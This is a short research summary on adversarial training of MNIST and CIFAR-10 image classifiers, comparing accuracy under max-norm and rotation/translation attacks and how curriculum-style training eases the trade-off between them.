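In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, MNIST networks trained on a single attack reached 91.4% accuracy under max-norm attacks and 94.6% under rotations and translations. The best network trained on both was less accurate, at 89.6% and 85.6%. The networks of Rowe and colleagues lost much less accuracy, so the size of the trade-off on MNIST evidently depends on the training method.

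The jointly trained network's errors also suggest that the two kinds of attack don't succeed fully independently. Max-norm attacks fooled the network on 10.4% of digits, spatial attacks on 14.4%, and at least one of them on 16.2%, so both worked on 8.6%. If their successes were independent, both would have worked on only about 1.5%. Some digits are evidently vulnerable to either kind of attack, even though the attacks change them differently.

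Kamath, Deshpande and colleagues found in *Can we have it all?* that the trade-off grows gradually and appears even when rotations and translations are random. As they raised ε in PGD training on MNIST, moving the digits changed the network's predictions more often. Conversely, training on wider rotations brought the digits closer to the decision boundary on average. The widest rotations can turn a 6 into a 9, so ambiguity in the task may explain part of that effect.

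When Kamath and colleagues retrained a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network on random rotations, its accuracy under PGD fell from 44.9% to zero. They had more success when they started with a network trained on rotations and gradually increased both the rotation range and ε. This method reached 37.2% accuracy under PGD and 63.0% under random rotations of up to 180°, compared with 32.8% and 53.7% when they used the full rotation range and full ε from the beginning.
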